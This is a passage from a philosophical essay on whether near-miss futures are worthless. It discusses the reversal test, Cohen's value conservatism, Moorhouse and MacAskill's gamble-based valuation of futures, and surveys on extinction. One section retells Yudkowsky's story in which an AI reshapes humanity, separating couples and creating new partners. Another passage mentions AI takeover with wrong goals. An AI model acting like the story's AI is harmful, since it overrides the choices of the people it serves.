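The reversal test assumes that on a graph of how good things are at each level of intelligence, only a few points will be peaks, so it would be a coincidence if humanity's current level were one of them. The same reasoning applies to lifespan. The US President's Council on Bioethics worried in a report that much longer lives might lose some of their worth, but said that it would not favour shorter ones either. Bostrom and Ord reply that the council needs to explain why the present maximum lifespan should be about right.

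Sometimes there is a good argument for keeping things as they are. The United States might be right to keep its old units of measurement even if metric units are better, because switching would be expensive. When a change offers a small gain but risks a large loss, leaving things alone may be prudent. Evolution may also have already set a quantity at its best level, as it probably has with the size of the heart relative to the body. Bostrom and Ord accept this evolutionary argument only where the quantity does the same job today as it did for our distant ancestors, involves the same trade-offs, and affects human well-being the way it affected reproduction. They don't think intelligence meets these conditions.

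They also devised a double reversal test, which is meant to take account of transition costs and risks. Suppose a poison that nobody can remove from the water supply is about to cause everyone mild brain damage. A gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to offset it, and people sensibly take it. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people cleverer than they were at the start unless they act. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this. But people who accept this outcome have a reason to think the therapy would have been good even if there had never been any poison, since it would have produced the same result.

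Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlooked a way to meet its burden of proof. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, since a wide range of levels is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one.

### Reversing the need for novelty

A judge hears about a civilisation that matches humanity in every respect except that its members need somewhat less novelty, and calls it a disaster. Would a civilisation whose members needed somewhat more novelty be an improvement?

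If the judge says yes, there is no sign of status quo bias, but the answer has a consequence that few supporters of the fragility thesis would want to accept. Humans need less novelty than that more restless civilisation does, so if a small shortfall is a disaster, a future shaped by ordinary human values is also a disaster compared with the one the restless civilisation would make.

If the judge says no, the human level has to be a peak, and most of the explanations that Bostrom and Ord allow don't apply. The difficulty of switching is irrelevant because the judge is comparing two finished worlds. Risk is irrelevant too, because the description specifies how each world turns out. Evolution may well have adjusted the human need for novelty to suit people who lived a few decades in small groups and had to find food, but there is no reason why the same level should suit a civilisation that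 lasts for billions of years. Yudkowsky would find the evolutionary explanation especially hard to use, since he insists that natural selection produced human desires without aiming at anything humans would call good.

A better explanation is that human values are the standard by which we judge the two worlds, so any departure from them counts as a loss. Someone who likes a certain amount of salt in their soup will dislike it with more or less, but that doesn't make them biased. Bostrom and Ord mention a case with the same structure, in which someone is exactly as well off as the average member of their society. Making that person either better or worse off increases inequality, so their present position is the best on that one measure.

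This explains why value might peak at the human level, but not why it should drop so steeply on both sides. A little too much salt makes soup only slightly worse. People also differ greatly in how much novelty they need, so it is unclear whose need sets the standard. If everyone were like the more placid half of humanity, the average need for novelty would be lower than it is now, but I doubt anyone would call that world worthless.

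Wei Dai guesses that thoughtful people would choose to reduce some of their boredoms. If that guess is right, it also means that the present level of boredom is not quite the best, even by human standards.

The double reversal test can be adapted too. Suppose a pollutant is about to make everyone crave more novelty, so that they tire of their friends and jobs within months. Everyone takes a drug that permanently lowers the craving by the same amount. Decades later the pollutant is about to clear, which will leave people more easily contented than they were before it arrived. Should they release more of it to stay as restless as they have always been? Because the drug and the pollutant cancel out, the people deciding still have the ordinary human need for novelty, so nobody can dismiss their answer as coming from altered minds.

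Many people would probably let the air clear, which suggests that they don't see a somewhat weaker need for novelty as a disaster. Their answer is less certain than it is for intelligence, though, and some may simply object to polluting the air. Anyone who would release the pollutant shows that they value the human level itself and aren't just accepting the default.

This does little to weaken Yudkowsky's example of a mind with no need for novelty. A mind at the opposite extreme, which can't bear to do anything twice, could hardly learn a language or keep a friend. Both extremes sound terrible, and a judge can say so without bias, because it is no coincidence if the ideal need for novelty lies somewhere between them. The test is a bigger problem for someone who extends the verdict on the extreme case to small differences in either direction.

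### Cohen's loyalty to what exists

Some philosophers think it is reasonable to prefer existing things. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. He thinks people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to them, and not only for the amount of value it contains. He also thinks people should accept some things as given.

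*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the first idea with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed the statue and used its rare material to carve an even more beautiful *Eve*. On Cohen's view he should have left it alone, because someone who would happily make the exchange values *David* only for the beauty it contains. A wedding dress illustrates the second idea, since a finer dress would not be the one its owner was married in. Cohen accepts that a large enough gain can justify a replacement, but thinks people should still regret what they have lost.

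Cohen extended this loyalty to human nature, including some of its faults. He asked whether he would want genetic engineers to eliminate envy, and answered that he would not want to lose all of our bad features, partly because they are part of what makes humans the particular creatures we cherish.

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) uses Cohen's principle to argue that status quo bias can be fully rational. He defines the bias as a tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, without requiring the preference to be irrational. He doesn't claim that existing is a merit in itself. If a genie offered to make Britain drive on the right without any drawbacks, most people would see no reason to insist on the left. But in the Book of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives him ten more children, and Job still has reason to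 wish he had kept his first children.

Nebel argues that this gives people who fail the reversal test a partial defence. Someone who opposes both higher and lower intelligence can say that either change would damage ways of life that already exist and are worth keeping. Someone who wants humans to be neither more nor less restless can give the same reply. But the level this reply defends depends on the level people already have. If humans had always been more placid, they would have had just as much reason to stay placid. The reply therefore explains why we might keep our current level, but doesn't show that it is better than any other.

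Other philosophers doubt that the examples support Cohen's principle. Pugh and colleagues imagine that Michelangelo has just finished *Eve* when he thinks of a better statue, which he could make only by destroying *Eve*. Replacing *Eve* seems much less objectionable than replacing *David*, which suggests that people care about a statue's long history more than its mere existence. In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) points out that someone who wants to maximise value can explain many such cases by counting historical significance as valuable. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) likewise argues that ordinary theories of value can accommodate our judgements about Cohen's own cases, although it offers a new case that might favour him.

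### Being sorry to lose what we have

If Cohen is right, people should keep a valuable thing even when its replacement would be better. Someone could therefore refuse to exchange *David* for *Eve* and still think *Eve* is very good. Likewise, a person could oppose every future that replaces humanity while granting that some of those futures would be magnificent.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, gives an example that resembles a near miss. People lose the capacity for sexual pleasure but become better able to enjoy intellectual pleasure, and they feel better overall. Nebel thinks it would be reasonable to regret the change, because a particular way of feeling good would have disappeared. That seems right, but it would be strange to add that these people's lives were now worth nothing.

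Loyalty to existing things is an especially weak reason to think that a future is worth no more than extinction, because extinction would also destroy every friendship, language and tradition that people now cherish. If a near-miss future destroys them too, the loss is the same in both cases, and anything good in that future is a gain over extinction. Losing these things can make a future worse than one that keeps them, but it can't make that future as bad as extinction.

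Conservatism can also apply to the more distant future. In the University of Oxford's *2015 Uehiro Lectures*, Samuel Scheffler argued that people's wish to sustain what they value gives them strong reason to care whether their successors survive and flourish. Someone who loves music or scholarship may want it to continue long after their own death, and the mind without boredom would continue neither. This is a reason to prefer successors who share our attachments, but it doesn't settle how good a future without those attachments would be for those living in it, or overall.

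Nebel warns that people may give the conservative principle too much weight and use it as a rationalisation. The danger is greatest where the present contains injustice or harm, which the principle gives no reason to preserve. Readers who compare an imagined future with the present are often comparing it with their own life, which may be much more pleasant than most people's.

### Two limits on the charge of bias

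Critics of the fragility thesis can't easily attribute the whole recoil to status quo bias, because the thesis is about how a near-miss future compares with the best feasible one, and the present is neither. If Yudkowsky is right that a good future would frighten us as our world would frighten Benjamin Franklin, then attachment to the present should lower people's opinion of both futures, and it wouldn't explain why one seems so much worse than the other.

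Whether the bias leaves the comparison intact depends on how it lowers people's ratings. Suppose, with invented figures, that a near miss is worth 60 and the best future 100. If people mark down everything unfamiliar by half, the ratings will be 30 and 50, and the near miss will still seem worth 60% of the best. If they instead take 50 points off each, the ratings will be 10 and 50, and the near miss will seem worth only a fifth of the best. In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's formula, every alternative to the status quo loses the same 17% of its support, which is closer to the first pattern, although the formula predicts how many people choose an option rather than how much they think it is worth.

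The bias might also affect one future more than the other. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, an experimental study, suggests that people may cling to the status quo more when the alternatives are unlike it. Someone who pictures the best future as a restored Earth full of happy people, and the near miss as a galaxy of identical minds, will probably penalise the near miss more, unlike someone who expects the best future to be just as strange. Critics could test for this by leaving out the present and asking people to compare a near miss with an equally alien future that has kept every human value. If people still thought the near miss was nearly worthless by comparison, attachment to the present would be a poor explanation for their judgement.

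The inhabitants of a near-miss world would presumably refuse to change places with us, but their refusal would be no evidence of whether their world was wonderful or worthless. Like L. A. Paul's vampires, they would be judging by their own tastes, and the fragility thesis predicts that they would refuse in either case. So although they might find our restless lives as appalling as we find theirs, this symmetry doesn't show that both reactions are just attachment to home.

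De Brigard's reversal of the experience machine avoids this difficulty because he changed only the situation his students imagined themselves in, not their values. Their answers could therefore reveal an attachment to the familiar. A mind without boredom differs from us in both its values and its surroundings, so if it turned down a human life, we couldn't tell whether its values or its surroundings were the reason.

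## Whether a bad reaction shows that a future is worthless or only worse

Suppose a reader pictures a near-miss future accurately, sets aside their own boredom, has no special attachment to the present, and still recoils. Their reaction shows that they would prefer something else, but not how much they would give up to get it. They may still think this future is much better than an empty one, just as a diner who sends back soup and asks for lobster may think soup is much better than going hungry.

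The fragility thesis is about how much worse a near miss is than the best feasible future. The near miss might be slightly worse, lose most of that future's value, or be no better than extinction, and a reader could dislike it in each case. Cosker-Rowland's participants, for example, preferred a real life to an equally pleasant illusory one, but they could have made that choice whether they thought the illusory life was nearly as good or worthless. A strong dislike doesn't show that the loss is large either, because people can be furious about a scratch on a new car.

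### Measuring worth with a gamble

Moorhouse and MacAskill place a future on the scale from extinction, at 0, to the best feasible future, at 1, by comparing it with a gamble. By the best feasible future they mean what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of how well they could go. The value of any future F between these two is then a probability:

*value of F = p, if having F for certain is exactly as good as a chance p of the best feasible future and a chance 1 − p of extinction*

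To find p, one can first ask a judge to compare having F for certain with a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. If the judge thinks the coin toss is better, F is worth less than 0.5 to them. One then lowers the chance of the best future to 25% and keeps adjusting it until the judge finds the two options equally good. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if it is worth more than 0.5, and a eutopia if more than 0.9.

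This only works for judges who can compare any two prospects and whose rankings aren't circular. They must also rank some gamble as exactly as good as F, and adding the same extra possibility to two gambles must not change which one they rank higher. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that a reasonable moral view can break these rules, for instance by treating some futures as impossible to compare. Someone who thinks a universe of endlessly replayed bliss can't be compared with other futures can't give it a number, so they can't call it worthless on this scale.

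The judge also has to say which prospect is better, not which one they would choose. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, a person could hope for a gamble and still think it very wrong to take such a risk for everyone else. To separate the two judgments, the judge can imagine that humans have no control over the outcome and ask which news they would rather hear.

Yudkowsky imagines a mind without boredom that would enjoy one experience until the end of time. Anyone who says that this future is worth less than 1% of the best feasible one must prefer a gamble with a 1% chance of the best future and a 99% chance of extinction to the certainty of the mind's future. If they think it is worth less than a millionth of the best one, they must still prefer the gamble when the chance of the best future is one in a million and extinction is the only other outcome.

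Some people who recoil from Yudkowsky's cases would probably accept this draw. His unconscious discoverer is the easiest case, because nobody in that universe experiences anything, so there seems to be little to lose. The mind without boredom would probably divide people. Those who think repeats add nothing would accept the draw, while those who think each replay is still a moment of great happiness might want much better odds. The deluded mind is harder to dismiss as worthless, because many of Weijers's participants judged a wholly illusory life better than an ordinary real one. I doubt that many people would prefer a 99% chance of extinction to a civilisation that differed from ours only in wanting somewhat less novelty.

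These are guesses, and the answers would need careful interpretation. A judge who hates gambling with everything might refuse even good odds, and so appear to value the near miss more than they do. But the method discourages exaggeration. Fyodor Dostoevsky wrote that for a few seconds of the bliss his epilepsy gave him, one could give up ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote this and doubt that he would have made the trade. A reader who calls a future worthless may be exaggerating in the same way, and asking which gambles they would accept is a way to find out.

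### Surveys that come close

No published survey appears to have asked people to choose between a flawed future and a gamble of this kind. The closest study compares extinction with a disaster that humanity survives. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit and asked 753 British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Those who chose the second difference thought extinction was uniquely bad, meaning much worse than a disaster from which humanity could recover. In a second study, the researchers asked 516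 Americans the same questions.

| What participants read about the future | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | Found extinction uniquely bad, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23% | 19% |
| A reminder that survivors could go on to a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors go on to a very long and extremely happy future | 77% | 67% |

Unlike the experience machine surveys, this one had people compare the differences in value between outcomes, not just rank them. The results suggest that people can do this and that their answers respond sensibly to how good the future would be. The answers also change easily, since a short reminder of the long term roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

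A small change to the design would test the fragility thesis. The researchers could tell participants that the survivors' distant descendants will live in a near miss, such as a civilisation with no desire for novelty. If participants think such a future is worthless, losing it shouldn't make extinction any worse, so the share who find extinction uniquely bad should be no higher than the 23% among participants who read nothing about the future. If the share came close to 77%, participants would be treating the near miss as well worth saving. Researchers could also ask participants directly whether a near miss is closer in value to the best feasible future or to extinction.

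Any such survey would need to describe extinction carefully. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that most participants assumed extinction would happen through a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering. People who picture that could prefer a near miss to extinction merely because nobody dies in agony. Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition also didn't specify what kind of extinction it meant. In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of their essay, the reader OscarD noted that a violent extinction would be worse than nothing, while one that followed a million pleasant years would be better. MacAskill agreed that he and Moorhouse should at least have written "near-term extinction", and that an outcome worth exactly 0 would have to be very specific.

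People also disagree about whether extinction, the zero point, is bad. In Coleman and colleagues' American and Chinese samples, about two-thirds thought extinction within a hundred years would be bad, but between 21% and 27% thought it would be neither good nor bad, and a few thought it would be good. When someone in the neutral group says that a near miss is no better than extinction, they may mean only that they don't mind the near miss.

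People's numerical answers are also unstable. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve society's highest priority, and the median answer was 20%. The median was 9.5% among participants who had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million people. If one extra question can halve the median answer, a survey about gambles could probably distinguish people who would accept a 1% chance of the best future from people who would insist on 50%, but probably not from people who would insist on 3%.

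### Adding and multiplying

When Moorhouse and MacAskill multiply factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, one low score does far more damage than it would to an average. Suppose there are five factors, and a future scores 0.9 on four of them and 0.1 on the last:

*average = (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 5 = 0.74*

*product = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.07*

A judge who averages the scores would give up the flawed future only for a gamble with at least a 74% chance of a future with perfect scores, while a judge who multiplies them would accept a 7% chance. Both would prefer the perfect future and might recoil from the flawed one.

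Whether the factors are multiplied or averaged makes an even bigger difference across many futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine five independent factors, each with a random score between 0 and 1, where every score is equally likely. Each factor has an expected score of 0.5, so the expected average is also 0.5. Because the factors are independent, their expected product is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. They put the best feasible future at the 99.9th percentile, where the product is about 0.48. A future better than three-quarters of the others has a product of only 0.034.

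Multiplying the scores therefore makes fewer than 2% of these futures at least half as good as the best feasible one, compared with about 69% if the same scores were averaged. Both calculations use the same futures, so the fragility comes entirely from multiplying.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give some reasons to treat the value of a future as a product of several factors. A world of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal, and so could a world of happy, diverse drones engineered to obey. Personal wealth is distributed roughly as if it were a product of many advantages, with a few people hundreds of times richer than those who lack just one or two. Someone who has every advantage except freedom from chronic pain may have a life closer to the median than to the best.

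The example of wealth shows that some things behave like several factors multiplied together, but economists can measure wealth in money, and nobody has a comparable measure of how good a future is. The example of chronic pain supports a milder conclusion than fragility, since the median human life is far from worthless.

They also argue that, on many moral views, the present world has one enormous flaw. Someone with cosmopolitan views might point to the millions of children who die each year from easily preventable diseases, and an opponent of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries. These examples are good evidence that people can live with a terrible flaw and hardly notice it. They are weaker evidence for multiplying, because a large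 harm can also cancel a large benefit by subtraction. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that they don't mean these views imply that the present world, if it continued, would be worse than extinction.

Someone's ranking of futures generally can't show whether they add or multiply their scores for things like happiness and novelty. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so multiplying the scores ranks futures in the same order as adding their logarithms. Unless there is some independent way to score happiness or novelty, the ranking fits both methods. The methods differ in how far apart they place the futures, and people's choices between gambles can measure that distance.

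An exception arises when a factor is exactly zero. If a lack of novelty multiplies everything else by zero, a universe that replays ecstasy forever is worth exactly as much as one that replays the mild pleasure of scratching an itch. Most people would probably prefer the ecstasy, though they might not think much of either universe. If one universe is better than the other, they can't both be worth nothing.

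A universe that replays agony would be worse than both, and worse than extinction, but multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 can't give a negative value. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply to the essay series that included Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument, considers this limit a major mistake, because humanity could easily produce a future of negative value. Simply allowing negative factors wouldn't fix the model, because two of them multiply to a positive number, so a future with two terrible flaws could be rated as good.

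The result also depends on the number of factors. With 100 random factors instead of five, the expected product falls from 0.03 to less than 10⁻²⁷. In the comments on the same summary, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that if value is that fragile, the future will be an extreme failure even after people improve it, because they will still get many factors wrong. MacAskill replied that this is true with 100 factors but may not be with five.

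Neither number comes from a count of what people value, and any count would depend partly on how finely values are divided. Suppose one person scores a future 0.1 for friendship. Another splits friendship into affection and loyalty, and scores each 0.1. The second person's product is ten times lower, although both are describing the same future.

The example also assumes that the factors are independent. Moorhouse noted in the same discussion that the expected value of the future can rise dramatically if the factors become more correlated, even when none of them improves. If the five random scores always rose and fell together, their expected product would be about 0.17, more than five times higher. A near miss comes from an agent that shares nearly all human values, so it would be odd to treat its scores as independent.

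### The common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill use their common-sense utopia to test the opposite intuition, that a pleasant future is nearly as good as a future can be. In this utopia, a hundred billion free and happy people can choose among many cultures, science continues to advance, bargaining has replaced war, and animals suffer very little. Most readers would probably put its value close to 1.

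Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this is probably a mistake. They don't find their own view intuitively obvious, because it implies that people should prefer a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. On some moral views, even a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

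They suggest that people overrate such futures for the same reason they overrate a pay rise. Someone thinks one more thing would make their life almost perfect, then gets it and finds something else to want. Similarly, people living in a future that now seems nearly ideal would get used to it and notice how much better it could be. But they could also become dissatisfied because their standards had risen, even if their future was as close to the best one as it had seemed. Their dissatisfaction would therefore make the original judgement less trustworthy without showing that it was too high.

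Contentment wouldn't show that such a world was nearly the best either. Future people might engineer themselves and their children to be satisfied with mediocre circumstances. They might also fail to notice that their society was too small, since hardly anyone today feels that a world would be better just because it had more people.

Population size matters enormously if value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on this assumption even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. They call a moral view fussy if few futures are close to the best according to it, and easygoing if many are. Views on which value keeps growing with resources are very fussy.

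One can avoid this by setting an upper limit on value that is low enough for the common-sense utopia to come near it. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views with such a limit are also fussy. Some of them add up the good and the bad separately and limit each total. On these views, a civilisation could fill the reachable universe with good things and still fall below half the possible value because of one solar system's worth of bad things.

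A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling is more easygoing, but it has a strange consequence. If a million galaxies of good exactly balanced a million galaxies of bad, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would lift the future from no better than extinction to mostly great. OscarD suggested multiplying average welfare by a function of population that grows ever more slowly. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the sudden jump, but thought it would probably favour near-term extinction.

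In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on a view without a ceiling and 0.8 on two views with one. Someone who gave the three views equal weight and averaged the values would get about 0.53, though Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that this way of combining moral views is arbitrary. The description of the utopia is the same for all three views, so a reader's delight in it can't show which value is right.

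Moorhouse and MacAskill can consistently overrule people's intuitions about gambles, because their case for fussiness also relies on arguments about scale and about how different goods combine. Someone whose case for fragility relies on people's recoil from imagined futures can't so easily dismiss the feeling that the common-sense utopia is nearly the best. The same people have both reactions, and both are about worlds far outside their experience. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that judgements about the future are especially prone to bias when neither experience nor theory constrains them, and that warning applies equally to both reactions.

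### Far from the best, but not worthless

A future can score close to 0 because it contains almost nothing good, or because the best feasible future is enormous. The ideal civilisation in the Milky Way scores one 20-billionth on the view without a ceiling. Judged by that score alone, it would count as worthless, even though everyone in it has an excellent life.

Moorhouse raised this problem himself in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, an online question-and-answer session in April 2026. He said that a future worth 0.00001 of the best feasible one may sound barren and hollow but could be far better than the present world, and all its joy and discovery would be real.

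Moorhouse and MacAskill mention, in another context, that around the 1920s cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. If value grows with resources, that discovery made the value of every future confined to one planet look a billion times smaller relative to the best future, even though the people in those futures would be just as happy as before.

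One can avoid this confusion by also comparing a near miss with something of fixed size, such as one peaceful and prosperous century on Earth. Someone who would choose that century, followed by painless extinction, over a universe of replayed bliss thinks the replays are worth very little. If they would choose the replays instead, they don't think the replays are worthless, though they may still think they waste most of what the universe could have held.

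Yudkowsky's near misses fill all the space they can reach, so they don't lose value by being small. On the view that value has no ceiling, a universe worth only 0.1% of the best one would contain as much value as 20 million galaxies of ideal civilisation, far more than the common-sense utopia. Anyone who holds that view but still prefers the common-sense utopia must think the near miss is almost completely worthless. But most people with that preference probably don't hold that view, since they would also refuse to give up the common-sense utopia for a 0.001% chance of something better. If they think the common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, their preference shows only that the near miss is worth less than 0.8.

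In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill guesses that if humanity avoids catastrophe, the future will be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. He doesn't count such a future among the "roughly zero-value" ones, which for him include extinction and a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. Assuming such a future is 10% as good as the best and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80%, he calculates that perfecting the futures in which humanity survives would add 36 times as much value as guaranteeing survival. If those futures were worth nothing unless perfected, guaranteeing survival alone would add no value.

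MacAskill and Guive Assadi go further in Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, rejecting the idea that most possible outcomes are "near-worthless or near-best" and arguing that people can substantially improve the long-term future without reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* defended a weaker version of the idea, on which most flaws that could become permanent and move the future away from the best outcomes would leave it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. A near miss worth 9% of the best feasible future would fit that description, but anyone who valued it at 9% would have to prefer it to a gamble with a 1% chance of the best future and a 99% chance of extinction.

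## Disagreement among the people who judge imagined futures

In January 2009 Yudkowsky published *Failed Utopia #4-2*, a short story about an AI that makes everyone happy in a way he thought readers would find appalling, but many of them liked the future it described.

The AI's maker, a "wise fool", wished only for people to be happy, and gave the AI 107 precautions to follow, such as not wanting to lie or to tamper with anybody's mind. The AI becomes enormously powerful in about three hours. It decides that men and women can't make each other as happy as partners designed for them could, so it moves the men to Mars and the women to Venus and creates those partners, who are conscious and have feelings of their own. Nobody ages, injuries heal, and guards in the air prevent killing. Stephen Grass, the main character, wakes up beside a beautiful stranger who is five minutes old. He vomits when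 he learns that he won't see his wife or daughter for a very long time. By then 89.8% of humanity has asked the AI to die. One of its precautions makes it shut down when the figure reaches 90%, but the changes it has made will remain after that.

The story illustrates an idea from Yudkowsky's essay *Interpersonal Entanglement*, where he finds it "all too easy to imagine" the two sexes retreating to opposite sides of the galaxy with their ideal partners. The story's future is a milder failure than those in *Value is Fragile*, because people keep their own minds and have friends, neighbours and a civilisation to rebuild.

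### Readers who liked the failed utopia

One reader called this world an epic improvement on the present and on almost every utopia they had read about. Another struggled to think of any reason not to prefer it. A third asked what was so bad about it, since people could build spaceships and reunite within a few decades. Someone replied that the most horrifying part was that by then people would be too happy with their new partners to want to reunite. One woman expected that she would still care about her father decades later, when she was sixty, however good her new partner was. Others said they would miss the internet and their card games, or complained that the AI had done nothing about suffering in general. One reader proposed the word "mehtopia" for a future much better than the present but much worse than it could have been.

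Yudkowsky found these disagreements "a bit shocking". He wondered whether his readers were being contrarian, and whether the same people would have attacked the story if he had called it *Successful Utopia #4-2*. A blog could test this by showing each title to half its readers. If approval depended on the title, we could learn little from it about the world in the story. But the original title might also have led some readers to judge the utopia a failure, because they had read in advance that it was one.

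One reader asked how much evidence it would take for Yudkowsky to stop suspecting contrarianism and conclude that he had been wrong. The question is fair, since he treats readers' dislike of the mind without boredom as a response to what that future is like and needs a reason to treat their approval of this future differently.

He also considered that he might have ranked the story's world lower only because he was comparing it with better ones. Several comments support this explanation. One reader thought most of the optimism arose because Yudkowsky had convinced everyone that much worse outcomes were much more likely. Another pointed out that people were comparing the story's world with human extinction, or with present life averaged over the whole species, including its poorest members.

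Yudkowsky then said that he would probably press a button that swapped the present for this world, because people are dying now and the swap would leave more time to build a better AI. So he and the readers who called it an improvement mostly agreed on the ranking, which from worst to best was paperclips, the present, the failed utopia, and something better that few of the readers had pictured. Much of their apparent disagreement about value was therefore about what to compare the story with. But his reason for pressing the button is partly about what people might do next, so it doesn't show how much he would value the failed utopia if it never changed.

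Readers also pictured different worlds. One doubted that broken marriages alone would make nearly 90% of humanity wish the AI dead within minutes, and concluded that it must have abandoned or killed the small children, which the story doesn't mention. Another assumed that the AI had placed the children with people who would be better for them. Readers who fill in such details differently can reach opposite verdicts even if each correctly judges the world they imagined.

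Even readers who agreed that the utopia had failed gave different reasons. Some objected to the broken families, some to the coercion, and one to having a partner created to suit his tastes. A critic complained that any five-year-old would ask about friends of the opposite sex, whom the story leaves out. A reader in a same-sex relationship said the story didn't move them, and guessed that a different story might have horrified them. Another reader suggested a version in which the AI creates nobody and only re-matches existing people with partners who suit them better, so that any remaining objection couldn't be to the artificial partners.

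We can't tell from the comments what share of the story's readers liked it, because people who disagree with an author may be more likely to comment. But the comments do show that an author can be badly wrong about how people will react to a future he designed to repel them.

### Professional philosophers

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) gives better figures for the experience machine. In late 2020, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 academic philosophers around the world to answer up to 100 questions online, and 1,785 completed the survey. Asked whether they would enter the experience machine, 76.9% said no, 13.3% said yes, and 9.7% gave another answer.

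Without that last group, 14.8% of the philosophers would enter, compared with 16% of the students who read Nozick's 1974 story in Weijers's survey. The groups answered different questions, and the philosophers already knew the arguments about the machine, but years of training don't seem to have changed the average verdict much. The verdict may be right, or both groups may share whatever bias produces it.

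A stable average also doesn't mean that individual philosophers have steadier intuitions. Löhr found philosophers only slightly better than laypeople at giving the same answer when irrelevant details of a case change.

Training in philosophy does not reliably produce agreement either. Philosophers agree more about the experience machine than about some other imagined cases, such as a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a copy from new matter. Of the philosophers who answered that question, 35.2% thought the person would survive and 40.1% thought they would die. Anyone who judges a future full of copied or uploaded minds has to take a side on this question.

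Richard Carrier, who has written about the survey on his website, considers its result on the experience machine largely useless, because nobody knows which machine the respondents had in mind. He has a point, since the survey's question was only "would you enter?" A philosopher might well enter Nozick's first machine, which lets people out every two years, but refuse his later one, which keeps them in for life. Respondents were also saying what they would do, not what a life in the machine is worth. Even so, 219 professional philosophers said they would enter some version of it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any competent judge can see such a life is worthless.

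Philosophers may also have learned their verdict along with the example. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that thought experiments are mainly "intuition pumps", which persuade or teach people but are not "an engine of discovery". For decades, teachers have presented the experience machine as a refutation of hedonism. If philosophers learned to refuse it in the same lecture where they first heard of it, their refusals are not independent pieces of evidence. Bourget and Chalmers say that a survey of philosophers could guide us to the truth only if philosophy tends to converge on the truth, and that it isn't clear whether it does.

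### Hedonists and their opponents on a universe of bliss

A hedonist might think that a future containing nothing but minds in endless bliss is the best feasible one, because it has as much as possible of what hedonists believe is the only thing that makes lives go well. The main rival view is the objective-list theory, on which things such as knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Someone who holds this theory will say that such a future lacks most of what is on the list.

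But objective-list theories usually count pleasure as a good too, so the universe still has an enormous amount of one good thing. An objective-list theorist who calls that universe worthless must also claim that pleasure counts for nothing when the other goods are missing, and many people who reject hedonism would reject that claim.

A hedonist and an objective-list theorist may both recoil from the same description of a future. The hedonist will attribute the reaction to imagined boredom or unfamiliarity, while the objective-list theorist will take it as a sign that something is missing. They disagree about how much evidence the reaction provides, so counting how many people have it would not settle the dispute. Stevenson thinks philosophers have misconceived the whole argument over experience machines, and that the cases don't elicit intuitions about what is good for a person.

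### What two judges are worth

Whether agreement is good evidence depends on why people agree. Take the earlier invented figures, on which judges recoil from 90% of worthless futures and 60% of good but strange ones, and suppose a future is equally likely to be either. One recoil has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the probability of worthlessness from 50% to 60%. If a second judge recoils independently, the ratios multiply:

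*1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and 2.25 ÷ (2.25 + 1) ≈ 69%*

If the second judge always reacts as the first does, perhaps because they share the same bias, the second recoil adds no evidence and the probability stays at 60%. Real judges fall somewhere between this case and full independence. The table includes a case where the second judge has a 50% chance of copying the first and otherwise reacts independently.

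| What the two judges do | Probability of worthlessness if they react independently | If the second copies the first half the time | If the second always copies the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both recoil | 69% | 64% | 60% |
| One recoils and one doesn't | 27% | 27% | Cannot happen |
| Neither recoils | 6% | 16% | 20% |

In the middle row, one judge has recoiled and the other hasn't, and the future is now probably good, because when judges recoil this easily, a calm reaction is stronger evidence than a recoil. It would take four independent recoils to outweigh one calm reaction.

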